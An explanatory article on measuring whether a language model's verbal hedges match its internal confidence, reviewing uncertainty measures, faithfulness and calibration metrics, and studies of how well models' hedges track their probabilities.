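# Does adding or removing hedges after generation separate a language model's stated confidence from its internal confidence?

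## Hedges, stated confidence and internal confidence

Some of a large language model's answers are flat ("it is"), and others contain a hedge ("it is probably", "I am not certain, but"). As it writes, the model also computes probabilities, which show how likely it is to give one answer rather than another. The wording may not match these probabilities. Developers can also change the wording afterwards, with a filter or a second model that adds or removes hedges, or they can train the model to hedge more or less.

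Suppose a researcher asks a model the same question ten times and gets answer A six times, B three times and C once. A user who asks once reads "It is A," until a filter between the model and the user changes this to "It is possibly A." Some doubt seems right, since the ten answers differed, but the filter had no access to them and would have added the same word if the model had answered A all ten times. This raises the question of whether the filter has made the sentence a more accurate report of the model's probabilities or only made it more cautious.

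We can't tell from a sentence alone whether adding or removing hedges has separated the model's stated confidence from its internal confidence. We have to measure both how confident the sentence sounds and how confident the model is, and the model's confidence is much harder to measure.

### From a question to a distribution over answers

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats the step until it picks a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, as Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, set out:

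P(answer | question) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token given the question, p₂ is the probability of the second token given the question and the first token, and so on to the end marker. *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (2025) illustrates why the end marker matters with the example of a model that assigns 0.8 to "vatican". Without the end marker, 0.8 is the total probability of every answer that begins with "vatican", including "vatican city".

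Given a question, the model thus assigns a probability to every possible reply, and each reply it gives is one sample. Developers can adjust the sampling with a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the software samples tokens at the model's own probabilities, while lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens. Suppose A, B and C are one-token answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature 0.5 these become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and close to zero the model answers A almost every time. A single reply doesn't show how likely the other answers were. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the question "Who pushed Big Bird?" A model named several Sesame Street characters across its answers, but still blamed Elmo in words that suggested certainty.

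Measured internal confidence also depends on temperature, so a figure for it is hard to interpret unless the temperature is given. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings. These models' probabilities matched their accuracy very badly, but recomputing the probabilities at temperature 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests.

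### What a hedge changes

The study of hedges builds on 1973 work by the linguist George Lakoff, who argued that membership of a category is a matter of degree and that hedges can make a statement vaguer or more precise, as *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) recounts. Work on language models mostly uses a narrower sense, in which a hedge is a word or phrase that lowers the commitment of a statement, such as "possibly" or "I think". A statement can also express doubt without such a word. For example, "It is either A or B" commits its writer to less than "It is A". *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) sets aside these implicit cases and focuses on explicit hedges.

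Stated confidence is how sure an answer makes the model appear, in words or as a number ("73%"). Yona and colleagues convert words to numbers by defining decisiveness as the probability that someone would assign to a claim based only on how the answer words it. A language model scores this from 0 to 1, and in the examples it is given, a claim with "I think" in front of it gets 0.8. Eikema and colleagues convert numbers to words, using a table that draws on a meta-analysis of how people use expressions of confidence. In the table, "possible" covers confidence above 0.40 and up to 0.55, "likely" covers confidence above 0.55 and up to 0.70, and "certain" covers everything above 0.90. By that table, the filter in the ten-sample case moved the stated confidence from the top of the scale to about a half.

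Perceived confidence is how sure a particular reader thinks the model is. Readers differ, and few have an exact number in mind when they read "possibly". Terranova and colleagues therefore asked native speakers of seven languages for lower and upper bounds on how likely the AI seemed to think its answer was correct. For the English answers, the bounds averaged 0.39 and 0.61. Italian and Hindi speakers assigned higher probabilities to the least certain expressions than English, French or German speakers did. The filter therefore cannot control what probability a reader infers from the wording it produces.

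### Four measures of internal confidence

Internal confidence is how strongly a model's output distribution favours an answer. Any measure of it is a proxy. For example, in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare stated confidence with token probabilities but warn against treating these probabilities as the true uncertainty. Researchers commonly use four measures, and the choice matters because different measures can give different results for the same text, as Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*.

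#### Length-normalised token probability

The obvious measure is the product given above. But every further token multiplies it by a number below one, so long answers end up with tiny probabilities whatever their content. Length normalisation corrects for this by taking the n-th root, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose the three tokens of "It is A" have probabilities 0.90, 0.95 and 0.60, ignoring the end marker. Their product is 0.51, and the score is its cube root, 0.80. Only the last token distinguishes A from B and C, and its probability is 0.60, but the two easier tokens raise the score. If the model instead writes "The answer to your question is A", with six easy tokens at 0.95 each and A still at 0.60, the score rises to 0.89 even though the answer is the same.

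The measure's main weakness is that it reflects the wording as well as the answer. Easy words raise the score, and *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) points out that one unusual word can lower the score of a whole answer. The filter's "possibly" may well be such a word. If the model gives it a probability of only 0.05 at that position, and the other probabilities stay the same, "It is possibly A" scores 0.40. The edit would then seem to have halved the model's confidence, although the model's preference for A over B and C had not changed. A study of edited hedges therefore has to measure confidence in the claim itself and exclude the words added around it.

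Long chains of reasoning contain many easily predicted tokens, which raise the length-normalised probability. *Probability is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on four sets of mathematics problems and found an average gap of 39.3 percentage points between this score and actual accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues, who normalise with the n-th root themselves, acknowledge that it has some empirical success but little theoretical justification. The normalised scores of all possible answers also need not add up to one.

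#### The probability of "true"

Kadavath and colleagues proposed putting the answer back in front of the model and asking about it. The prompt repeats the question, gives the proposed answer and offers two options, true and false. The probability of the option "true" is the score, known as P(True). Rescaled so that the two options add up to one, it is:

P(True) = p(true) / (p(true) + p(false))

If the model puts 0.66 on "true", 0.22 on "false" and the rest on other tokens, P(True) is 0.66 / (0.66 + 0.22) = 0.75. The answer is part of the input, so the probabilities of its individual words no longer enter the score directly. But P(True) measures a later judgement about the answer, which can differ from the preference that produced it.

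That judgement also shifts easily with the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues found that without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Models were also worse at judging their own samples than answers from elsewhere. Kadavath and colleagues noted that a language model had no explicit way to distinguish the tokens it had written from other tokens. Chat systems have since added markers for the user's and assistant's turns. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used these markers to show six open-weight models the same answers to multiple-choice questions, once as the assistant's own response and once as part of the user's message. P(True) was 15.8 percentage points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The difference ranged from 7 points in one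 Qwen3 model to 31 in a small Gemma 3 model. With the average shift, an answer that gets 0.75 in the assistant's turn would get about 0.59 in the user's.

#### Sample consistency

Sample consistency starts from repeated answers, as in the opening case. Yona and colleagues define the confidence in a claim a as one minus the share of k fresh answers that contradict it:

C(a) = 1 − (number of samples that contradict a) / k

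Four of the ten samples contradict "It is A", so its consistency is 0.6. If the reply had been "It is B", its consistency would be 0.3. Yona and colleagues draw 20 samples and use a judge model to identify contradictions. On 100 examples, the resulting scores correlated at 0.97 with scores from their own labels. They test for contradiction rather than sameness of meaning because models often elaborate. "Honolulu, Hawaii" and "Hawaii" differ in meaning, but alternating between them doesn't suggest that a model is uncertain about where Barack Obama was born.

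With that choice, a lack of contradiction counts as support. The judge is told to treat an evasive reply as no contradiction, so if the four dissenting samples had been refusals, "It is A" would have scored a perfect 1.0. Vague answers also score higher, since little contradicts them.

Small samples add noise. With ten samples, an estimated rate of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.15, so the model's real rate could easily be 0.45 or 0.75. In Eikema and colleagues' table, 0.45 corresponds to "possible" and 0.75 to "quite likely". With reasoning models, it is also unclear what to compare, because a second run may take quite different steps. Gani and colleagues get around this by restarting the model from a fixed point in its reasoning and sampling ten short continuations.

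#### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, sort the sampled answers by meaning and then measure how widely the probability spreads over the meanings. Two answers share a meaning if each implies the other in the context of the question. With P(c) for the total probability of a meaning c, semantic entropy is:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Grouping answers by meaning can greatly reduce the measured entropy. In an example from the same paper, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 when the three strings are counted separately, and falls to 0.33 when the two Paris answers are combined into one meaning with a probability of 0.9.

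Farquhar and colleagues add a version of semantic entropy that uses only the share of samples in each group, so it doesn't need token probabilities. In the opening case, where the samples split six, three and one, it gives 0.90. It would give 0 if all the samples agreed and 1.10 if they split evenly across three meanings.

Semantic entropy is calculated for a question, not for each answer. The model gave A six times and C once, but "It is A" and "It is C" both have an entropy of 0.90. High entropy can therefore show that a question calls for some hedge, but not how strong the hedge on a given answer should be. The method can also group answers wrongly. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method treated these as different meanings and reported uncertainty, although a contradiction test would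 have accepted both answers.

#### Which measure is best?

Farquhar and colleagues compared several measures by how often a correct answer gets a higher confidence score than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy scored 0.790, P(True) 0.698 and an entropy based on length-normalised probabilities 0.691. Such rankings can depend heavily on how answers are marked right or wrong. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) varied the marking procedure in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. Perplexity, the inverse of length-normalised token probability, ranked among the top three methods 12.5% of the time under their reference grading and 44.4% under the grading most favourable to it.

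These comparisons score a measure by how well it predicts which answers are correct. A measure might do that well and still poorly describe how the model's own probabilities are distributed.

### Sure and wrong

The phrase "what the model knows", which people often use to describe internal confidence, is less precise than any of the four measures, because knowledge depends on the world as well as on the model. A model that has learned a common misconception may give the same false answer ten times out of ten, which gives a sample consistency of 1.0 and a semantic entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is not meant for such errors. It is designed to detect wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed.

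Yona and colleagues imagine a model that learned from conspiracy forums and is highly confident in a falsehood. Stating the falsehood flatly would mislead the reader, even though it would accurately reflect the model's confidence. A hedge would suit the facts but understate that confidence. Both problems seem worth solving, but they are separate, and hedging in line with internal confidence only makes the model's words match its confidence.

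A model can also appear unsure when it knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three times in four and so appear to know a good deal. A model that knows exactly what a composite number is might still give ten different correct ones, and its semantic entropy would then be 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. Yona and colleagues therefore restrict their tests to questions with a single correct answer, where a spread of answers can at least count as a sign that the model is unsure.

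### Four ways to change the hedges

An outside editor can remove hedges, add them without measuring anything, or add them based on a measurement, whereas training changes the model that writes them.

| Change | What guides it | What happens in the ten-sample case |
|---|---|---|
| Blind edit | A rule or second model with no estimate of the model's confidence | "It is A" becomes "It is possibly A", and would do so at any split |
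| Deletion | Usually a preference for direct prose | Had the model written "It is probably A", the user would read "It is A" |
| Signal-driven edit | An estimate of confidence in this answer, such as sample consistency | A consistency of 0.6 turns "It is A" into "It is likely A" |
| Training | Example answers or rewards | The model writes a different sentence itself, and the split may change too |

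Deleting hedges without an estimate of the model's confidence is also a blind edit. It has its own row because it can remove information about that confidence, while adding hedges blindly only fails to provide it.

Editing a finished answer does not change the six-three-one split. It can alter the model's probabilities only if the edited text becomes input for the next turn. Training changes the model itself, so it can shift both stated and internal confidence, and a change in either may improve the match between them. Eikema and colleagues combine editing with training. They sample answers from a model, compute the consistency of each, insert the matching hedge from their table and train the model on the result. They then have to check that the model's answers are still distributed much as before, because the hedges were chosen to fit the earlier distribution.

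Whether any of these changes separates stated from internal confidence depends on whether the two were linked beforehand and how the change affects that link. Suppose one model writes "probably" when its sampled answers disagree and doesn't hedge when they agree, while a second model adds "probably" at random. Deleting every hedge makes both models' answers sound equally sure, but only the first model's readers lose useful information. A third model that never hedges has no link to break, and adding hedges according to its internal confidence could create one. Distinguishing these cases requires a score for how well words match probabilities, answer by answer, before and after the edit.

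## Faithful, calibrated and informative: three tests for a hedge

Researchers judge hedges in three ways. Faithfulness compares the hedge on an answer with the model's internal confidence in that answer. Calibration compares stated confidence with the share of answers that are correct. Discrimination measures whether wrong answers sound less sure than correct ones. A filter that adds hedges can improve one of these and worsen another.

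### Faithfulness, claim by claim

Yona and colleagues score an answer by the gap between how sure each claim in it sounds and how sure the model is of that claim. For an answer with n claims:

F = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |D(a) − C(a)|

D(a) is the decisiveness of claim a, C(a) is its sample consistency, and the sum runs over all the claims. In the ten-sample case, "It is A" has a decisiveness of 1.0 and a consistency of 0.6, so F is 0.6. If the filter changes this to "It is possibly A" and the new wording has a decisiveness of 0.5, F rises to 0.9. If all ten samples had been A, the same edit would have lowered F from 1.0 to 0.5.

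Because the formula uses absolute gaps, too much hedging on one claim can't make up for too little on another. Suppose a model writes that Barack Obama is an American politician, with a consistency of 1.0, and adds his birth year, with a consistency of 0.5. If it states the first claim flatly and gives the year with a decisiveness of 0.5, F is 1.0. If it instead hedges the first claim and states the year flatly, both gaps are 0.5 and F falls to 0.5, even though the answer contains the same amount of hedging.

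F also depends on the judge model that scores decisiveness. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) rewrote 300 answers to include known hedges and compared judges' scores with human survey ratings of those hedges. Scores from the 2024 setup correlated at only 0.21 with the human ratings, compared with 0.67 for their own setup. Gani and colleagues later reached 0.88 on a similar test with a newer judge. Small differences between older faithfulness scores therefore deserve little weight.

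A plain average of F over a dataset depends heavily on how confident the model is. For a model that always sounds certain, it equals the average internal confidence. On a set of 100 questions, such a model would score 0.92 if its internal confidence were 1.0 on 90 of them and 0.2 on the other ten. Yona and colleagues therefore introduced conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. They sort the answers into ten bins by internal confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), average F within each bin, and then average the bins with equal weight. In this example, only two bins contain answers, with averages of 1.0 and 0.2, so cMFG is 0.60 if we leave out the empty bins.

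### Calibration and discrimination

Neither F nor cMFG takes account of whether an answer is correct. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, write as:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here N is the number of answers, b is a bin of answers with similar confidence, and n_b is the number of answers in that bin. A perfect score is 0. The result depends somewhat on how the bins are drawn. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) warns that bins of equal width give biased results when samples are small or most confidence values lie close together. Researchers can calculate ECE for internal confidence or for stated confidence, and the two can differ greatly for the same model.

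The usual score for discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which Farquhar and colleagues used to compare measures of internal confidence. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is chance. According to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), only the order of the confidences matters, so halving every stated confidence would leave the AUROC unchanged.

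An invented example shows how far the tests can disagree. A model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them its consistency is 0.9 and it gets 45 right, and on the other 50 its consistency is 0.3 and it gets 15 right, for an overall accuracy of 60%. The first four rows of the table use these figures, and the last row changes the accuracy.

| Stated confidence | Average F | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
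| 60% on every answer | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% or 30%, matching its consistency | 1.00 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 100% where consistency is 0.9, 90% where it is 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| 100% on correct answers, 0% on wrong ones, set by an editor with an answer key | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 90% or 30%, matching its consistency, but half of each group is correct | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that is "60% sure" of every answer and right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its hedges don't help a reader find the 40% of answers that are wrong. The editor with the answer key marks every wrong answer, yet its hedges are no more faithful than the constant 60%, because they are based on the key, not on the model's confidence. In the last row, the hedges report the model's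 confidence exactly, but that confidence is unrelated to whether the answers are correct.

Many papers also report the Brier score, which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) defines as the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The Brier score does distinguish the first two rows, with 0.24 for the constant 60% and 0.15 for the model that states its consistency. But it doesn't show whether a high score comes from poor calibration or poor discrimination.

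Such splits also occur in practice. Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with a reward for well-calibrated confidence. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not improve, because the model used only a few confidence values, all of them high. The trained model answered 39.1% fewer questions correctly on one mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the reverse in several model families, whose confidence separated correct from incorrect answers well but had a high ECE.

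### What a constant hedge scores on cMFG

On calibration and discrimination together, a constant hedge is easy to detect, since its AUROC is always 0.5. On cMFG it can do surprisingly well. Suppose a filter gives every answer the same decisiveness d, and the model's internal confidence v takes all values from 0 to 1. cMFG gives every level of confidence equal weight, so the score follows directly from the definition:

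cMFG = 1 − ∫₀¹ |d − v| dv = 1 − [d² + (1 − d)²] / 2 = 0.5 + d(1 − d)

Always sounding certain (d = 1) gives 0.50. Putting "I think" in front of every answer, at the decisiveness of 0.8 that Yona and colleagues use in their examples, gives 0.66. A constant decisiveness of 0.5 gives 0.75, although the reader learns nothing from it about any single answer. Averaging over the ten bins also gives 0.75, because their midpoints, from 0.05 to 0.95, are on average 0.25 away from 0.5. With real data the result would be approximately 0.75, not exactly, because confidence values are not spread evenly within each bin.

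This conflicts with the published interpretation of the score. Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for wording that is independent of internal confidence, and say that a model scores 0.5 by always answering decisively or by choosing a random level of decisiveness. The calculation gives 0.5 for always answering decisively, but 0.67 for a random level that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Any wording that is independent of confidence scores 0.5 plus the average of d(1 − d), where d is decisiveness, which is between 0.50 and 0.75. So 0.5 is the lowest score such wording can get, and not necessarily a typical one.

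Later papers have repeated the original reading. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives 0.5 as the baseline when decisiveness and confidence are unrelated, and Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, apply the same baseline to constant confidence. Eikema and colleagues add that a score of 0 means decisiveness is the inverse of confidence. But a model whose decisiveness is exactly that inverse (d = 1 − v) also scores 0.50. When all confidence levels are represented, no wording can score below 0.25.

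| How the wording is chosen | cMFG | Rank correlation with internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Always certain (d = 1) | 0.50 | Undefined |
| Inverted (d = 1 − v) | 0.50 | −1 |
| "I think" every time (d = 0.8) | 0.66 | Undefined |
| Random, evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Too sure, but in the right order (d = 0.6 + 0.4v) | 0.70 | 1 |
| The same hedge every time (d = 0.5) | 0.75 | Undefined |
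| Matching (d = v) | 1.00 | 1 |

A blind filter could thus raise the cMFG of a model that always sounds certain from 0.50 to 0.75 without using any information about its answers. The filtered model would even score higher than one that sounds too sure throughout but whose wording ranks its answers perfectly by internal confidence. Readers could learn to discount the second model's tone, but the filtered model's wording wouldn't help them tell which answers it is more confident in.

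cMFG therefore needs a second number beside it. A rank correlation, such as Spearman's, shows whether the answers that sound surer are also those in which the model is more confident. It is undefined when every answer has the same decisiveness, and in that case a measure of spread, such as the standard deviation of decisiveness, reveals the problem. Zhang and colleagues report correlation and distance separately for a similar reason, noting that the distance between two confidence scores can be small when both are concentrated in a narrow range. The main finding of Yona and colleagues survives the correction. Without special instructions, the models they tested never hedged, and for such models 0.5 is the right baseline. They also plotted decisiveness against confidence for two of the best results with hedges and found only a weak correlation.

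When a model's confidence covers only part of the range, some of the ten bins are empty, and researchers have to leave them out or fill in a value. Suppose a model's confidence always lies between 0.6 and 1.0 and its hedges match it exactly. If we set the six empty bins to 0.5, its cMFG is only 0.70. Both Gani and colleagues and Liu, Caciularu and colleagues therefore use a revised score called cMFG*. To compute it, they sort the answers by internal confidence, split them into groups of equal size, and weight each group's average F by the width of the confidence range it covers. The model in this example then scores 1.0.

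But constant hedging scores even higher under the revision. If every answer from this model had a decisiveness of 0.8, the average gap would be 0.1 and cMFG* would be 0.90. If the model never hedged, cMFG* would be 0.80. The narrower the range of a model's confidence, the less we can infer about its hedges from a high cMFG*.

### The argument for aiming at faithfulness

A developer has to decide which of the three tests matters most. Yona, Geva and Matias argue for faithfulness, for factual questions that have a clear answer and that the model answers without a search engine or other tools.

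They start from the conjecture that models cannot fully separate their truths from their errors. They support it with published results in which the AUROC of models' confidence on realistic factual questions is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. They also point out that probes, small classifiers that predict truth or falsehood from a model's internal activity, often fail on new kinds of data.

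A model that avoids errors by declining to answer can also discard valid answers. Yona, Geva and Matias simulated 25,000 answers with nearly perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut the error rate from 25% to 5%, the simulated model had to discard 52% of its valid answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at an AUROC of about 0.95 or higher.

These error rates are shares of all questions, including those the model declines. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would at first get 750 right and 250 wrong. After the cut, it would give about 360 right answers and 50 wrong ones and decline the other 590. About 12% of the answers it still gave would be wrong, so reducing that share to 5% would mean losing more than 52% of the correct answers.

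Hedging is a way to keep the valid answers. Suppose a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of a group of answers. Declining to answer loses the 60% that are correct, and stating them all flatly presents the 40% that are wrong as certain. If the model hedges, the user gets all the answers with a warning. Yona, Geva and Matias propose reserving the word "hallucination" for errors that a model states confidently, and treating a hedged error as a hypothesis.

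The last premise is that a model can, in principle, report its own uncertainty. It only has to detect its level of confidence, say 0.6, and choose a matching hedge. Everything this requires is inside the model, so it can do this without determining whether the answer is true. They therefore conclude that faithfulness is a feasible aim, while eliminating errors is not.

The first premise could be too pessimistic. The AUROC figures come largely from models released in 2023 and 2024, and better probes might find a signal of truth that present methods miss. Yona, Geva and Matias reply that this would require a representation of truth that works for the whole range of rare facts, and they doubt that one exists. Either way, the argument requires only the modest assumption that discrimination is imperfect.

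The premise about feasibility is less secure. A model may not be able to use its confidence while writing, even though that confidence can be computed from its weights. Sample consistency can be measured only across many replies, but the model has to choose its hedge within one. An outside program can draw the extra samples and pick the hedge afterwards, so the premise is more plausible for signal-driven edits than for a model that hedges unaided.

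#### Does a faithful report of a mistaken belief help anyone?

In the 100-question example, the model that states its own consistency gives five wrong answers with 90% confidence. Yona, Geva and Matias call such errors "honest mistakes" and leave them to efforts to expand models' knowledge.

This reply works well enough if internal confidence is roughly calibrated, as their 60% example assumes. But they acknowledge that post-training tends to make models overconfident. Suppose a model's samples agree 90% of the time but only 70% of those answers are correct. In Eikema and colleagues' table, the faithful hedge is "very likely" and the calibrated one is "likely". No wording can satisfy both tests, and a reader who has to act on the answer is better off with "likely". Liu, Yona and colleagues found such a conflict in practice, where established methods for matching confidence to accuracy could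 make hedges less faithful.

A faithful hedge also ranks answers no better than the internal confidence it reports, so imperfect discrimination still leads readers to reject valid answers. In the simulation, a reader who wanted the same 5% error rate and relied on the hedges alone would have to ignore the same 52% of valid answers. But the reader, rather than the model, now decides how much confidence to require. The reader can set a strict standard for a medical dose and a loose one for a pub quiz, and can look up a doubtful answer that a stricter model would have withheld. These benefits are real, but smaller than the claim that the trade-off "dissolves" suggests.

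#### Don't users just want correct answers?

Another objection is that users care about correct answers, not a model's probabilities, or that they prefer a decisive tone. Yona, Geva and Matias respond that faithfulness should complement work on accuracy, not replace it. They add that hedges need not be intrusive, since a model can hedge one date or one line of code in a long answer and leave the rest unhedged.

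The objection is right that faithfulness has only indirect value for such users. They want a hedge that predicts errors, and a faithful hedge does this only as well as internal confidence does. With an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85, a correct answer has higher internal confidence than a wrong one in about 70% to 85% of comparisons. This is useful information that an unhedged answer leaves out. But because internal confidence is an imperfect guide to errors, anyone who edits hedges for users' benefit should also measure calibration and discrimination. Faithfulness and the rank correlation are the relevant tests for the narrower question of whether an edit has separated stated from internal confidence.

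### Another meaning of "faithfulness"

Some authors use "faithful" to mean agreement with the truth. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which also describes a system for rewriting hedges, calls stated confidence faithful if a reader would be little surprised to learn whether the answer was correct. In research on reasoning models, "faithful" instead describes written reasoning that reflects the computation that produced the answer.

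Yeh and colleagues treat stated confidence as a spread of probabilities, because readers differ in how they take the same words. They describe the spread with a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α / (α + β), and a larger sum α + β means that readers agree more closely. When the truth comes out, they add 1 to α if the answer was correct or 1 to β if it was wrong. Their score, Faithfulness Divergence, is:

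FD = (α + β) × KL(updated ‖ original)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and a lower FD is better.

The same edit can make an answer more faithful in one meaning and less faithful in the other. Suppose a model gives the same false answer in all ten samples, worded with a decisiveness of 0.9. Readers' estimates also average 0.9, with α = 9 and β = 1. A filter then adds "possibly", which lowers both the decisiveness and the readers' average to 0.5, with α = 5 and β = 5. FD improves from about 3.7 to 0.5, because readers are now much less surprised by the truth. But F falls from 0.9 to 0.5, because the answer no longer expresses the model's certainty.

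## How well models' own hedges match their internal confidence

Most studies suggest that a model's hedges carry a little information about its internal confidence, so deleting them would lose that information. Models rarely hedge unless instructed to, and the hedges they write when instructed match their internal confidence only loosely.

### Hedging with and without an instruction

In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested two GPT models and three Gemini models on two sets of factual questions. When the prompt didn't mention uncertainty, every cMFG score was between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling the models to hedge when uncertain raised some models' scores and made almost no difference to others. Gemini Ultra got the highest score, 0.70, on PopQA, a dataset with many questions about little-known subjects. Adding worked examples to the instruction raised GPT-4's score on PopQA from 0.58 to 0.63 but lowered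 Gemini Ultra's from 0.70 to 0.53. No model reached the score of about 0.75 that a model would get by using the same medium-strength hedge in every answer.

Liu, Yona and colleagues extended the test in 2025 to 16 models and ten datasets, which included factual recall, mathematics, science and common sense. When the models were not told to hedge, their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and many answers sounded almost certain even when the model's samples disagreed. With the best of several short prompts for each dataset, the averages rose to 0.50 to 0.62. The wording of the request made little difference.

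Some of the lowest scores can't be due to wording alone. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.00 on one dataset, but the minimum score is 0.25 when a model's confidence covers the full range, so its confidence on that dataset must have covered only part of it. The same may be true of other very low scores.

The same study compared average decisiveness with average internal confidence across datasets. For 14 of the 16 models, the rank correlation was between −0.22 and 0.23 and not statistically significant. The highest correlation, 0.65, came from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions. Because these correlations use dataset averages, they don't show how well the hedge on a single answer matched the model's confidence in it.

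#### What MetaFaith's prompts add

Liu, Yona and colleagues then developed MetaFaith, a method in which a language model such as GPT-4o writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. The most effective version describes the answering model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and includes examples of hedges. Averaged over the datasets, these prompts raised cMFG by up to 0.30 compared with no instruction and by up to 0.24 compared with a basic one. Accuracy stayed about the same, and human raters preferred the MetaFaith answers to those from the basic instruction 83% of the time.

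To find out which part of the prompt mattered, the researchers removed the description of the model's self-awareness and kept the examples of hedges. The table gives the cMFG scores on PopQA. A range means that prompts from two different models gave slightly different results.

| Model | Basic instruction | Examples of hedges only | Full MetaFaith prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
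| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The examples alone produced at least half of the gain in every model. The highest score in the table is also no better than the score of a constant hedge, so the prompts may simply have made the models hedge more. Liu, Yona and colleagues evaluated the prompts by cMFG, accuracy and human preference, which can't show whether that happened.

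#### More favourable results

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, reached a more favourable view of instructed hedging. They objected that Yona and colleagues had checked their decisiveness scores against only 18 phrases, so they collected human ratings for thousands of hedged sentences and trained a small model to predict the ratings. The model's typical error on new sentences was about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 17 for GPT-5 using the 2024 scoring prompt.

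They used this tool to score hedges on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4's hedges had an ECE of 0.54 and an AUROC of 0.62 when the prompt contained only the question. Adding an instruction to hedge when uncertain lowered the ECE to 0.20 and raised the AUROC to 0.82. The same instruction barely changed GPT-5's scores. Its ECE stayed at 0.47, and its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.53.

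These results show that some models can flag many of their errors when asked. Tao and colleagues compared the hedges with correctness, so the results don't show that the hedges match internal confidence. The researchers also counted a refusal as zero confidence when calculating the AUROC, so a model could improve its score by declining more of the questions it would have got wrong.

### Confidence as a number

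Hedges have to be converted to numbers before we can compare them with probabilities, and the conversion adds error. Zhang and colleagues avoided this step by asking 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. On eight tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, they compared the rating with the probability of the option the model chose. Across individual questions, the correlation averaged 0.135, so the ratings account for about 2% of the variation in the probabilities.

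Averaging both kinds of confidence over each combination of task, model and prompt made the result look much better, with a correlation of 0.48 between the averages. Suppose a model rates its confidence at 9 on every question of an easy task and at 7 on every question of a hard one. If its probabilities are also higher on the easy task, the averages will agree. But the ratings won't show which questions within a task the model is less sure about, and a reader needs to know this to decide whether to check a particular answer.

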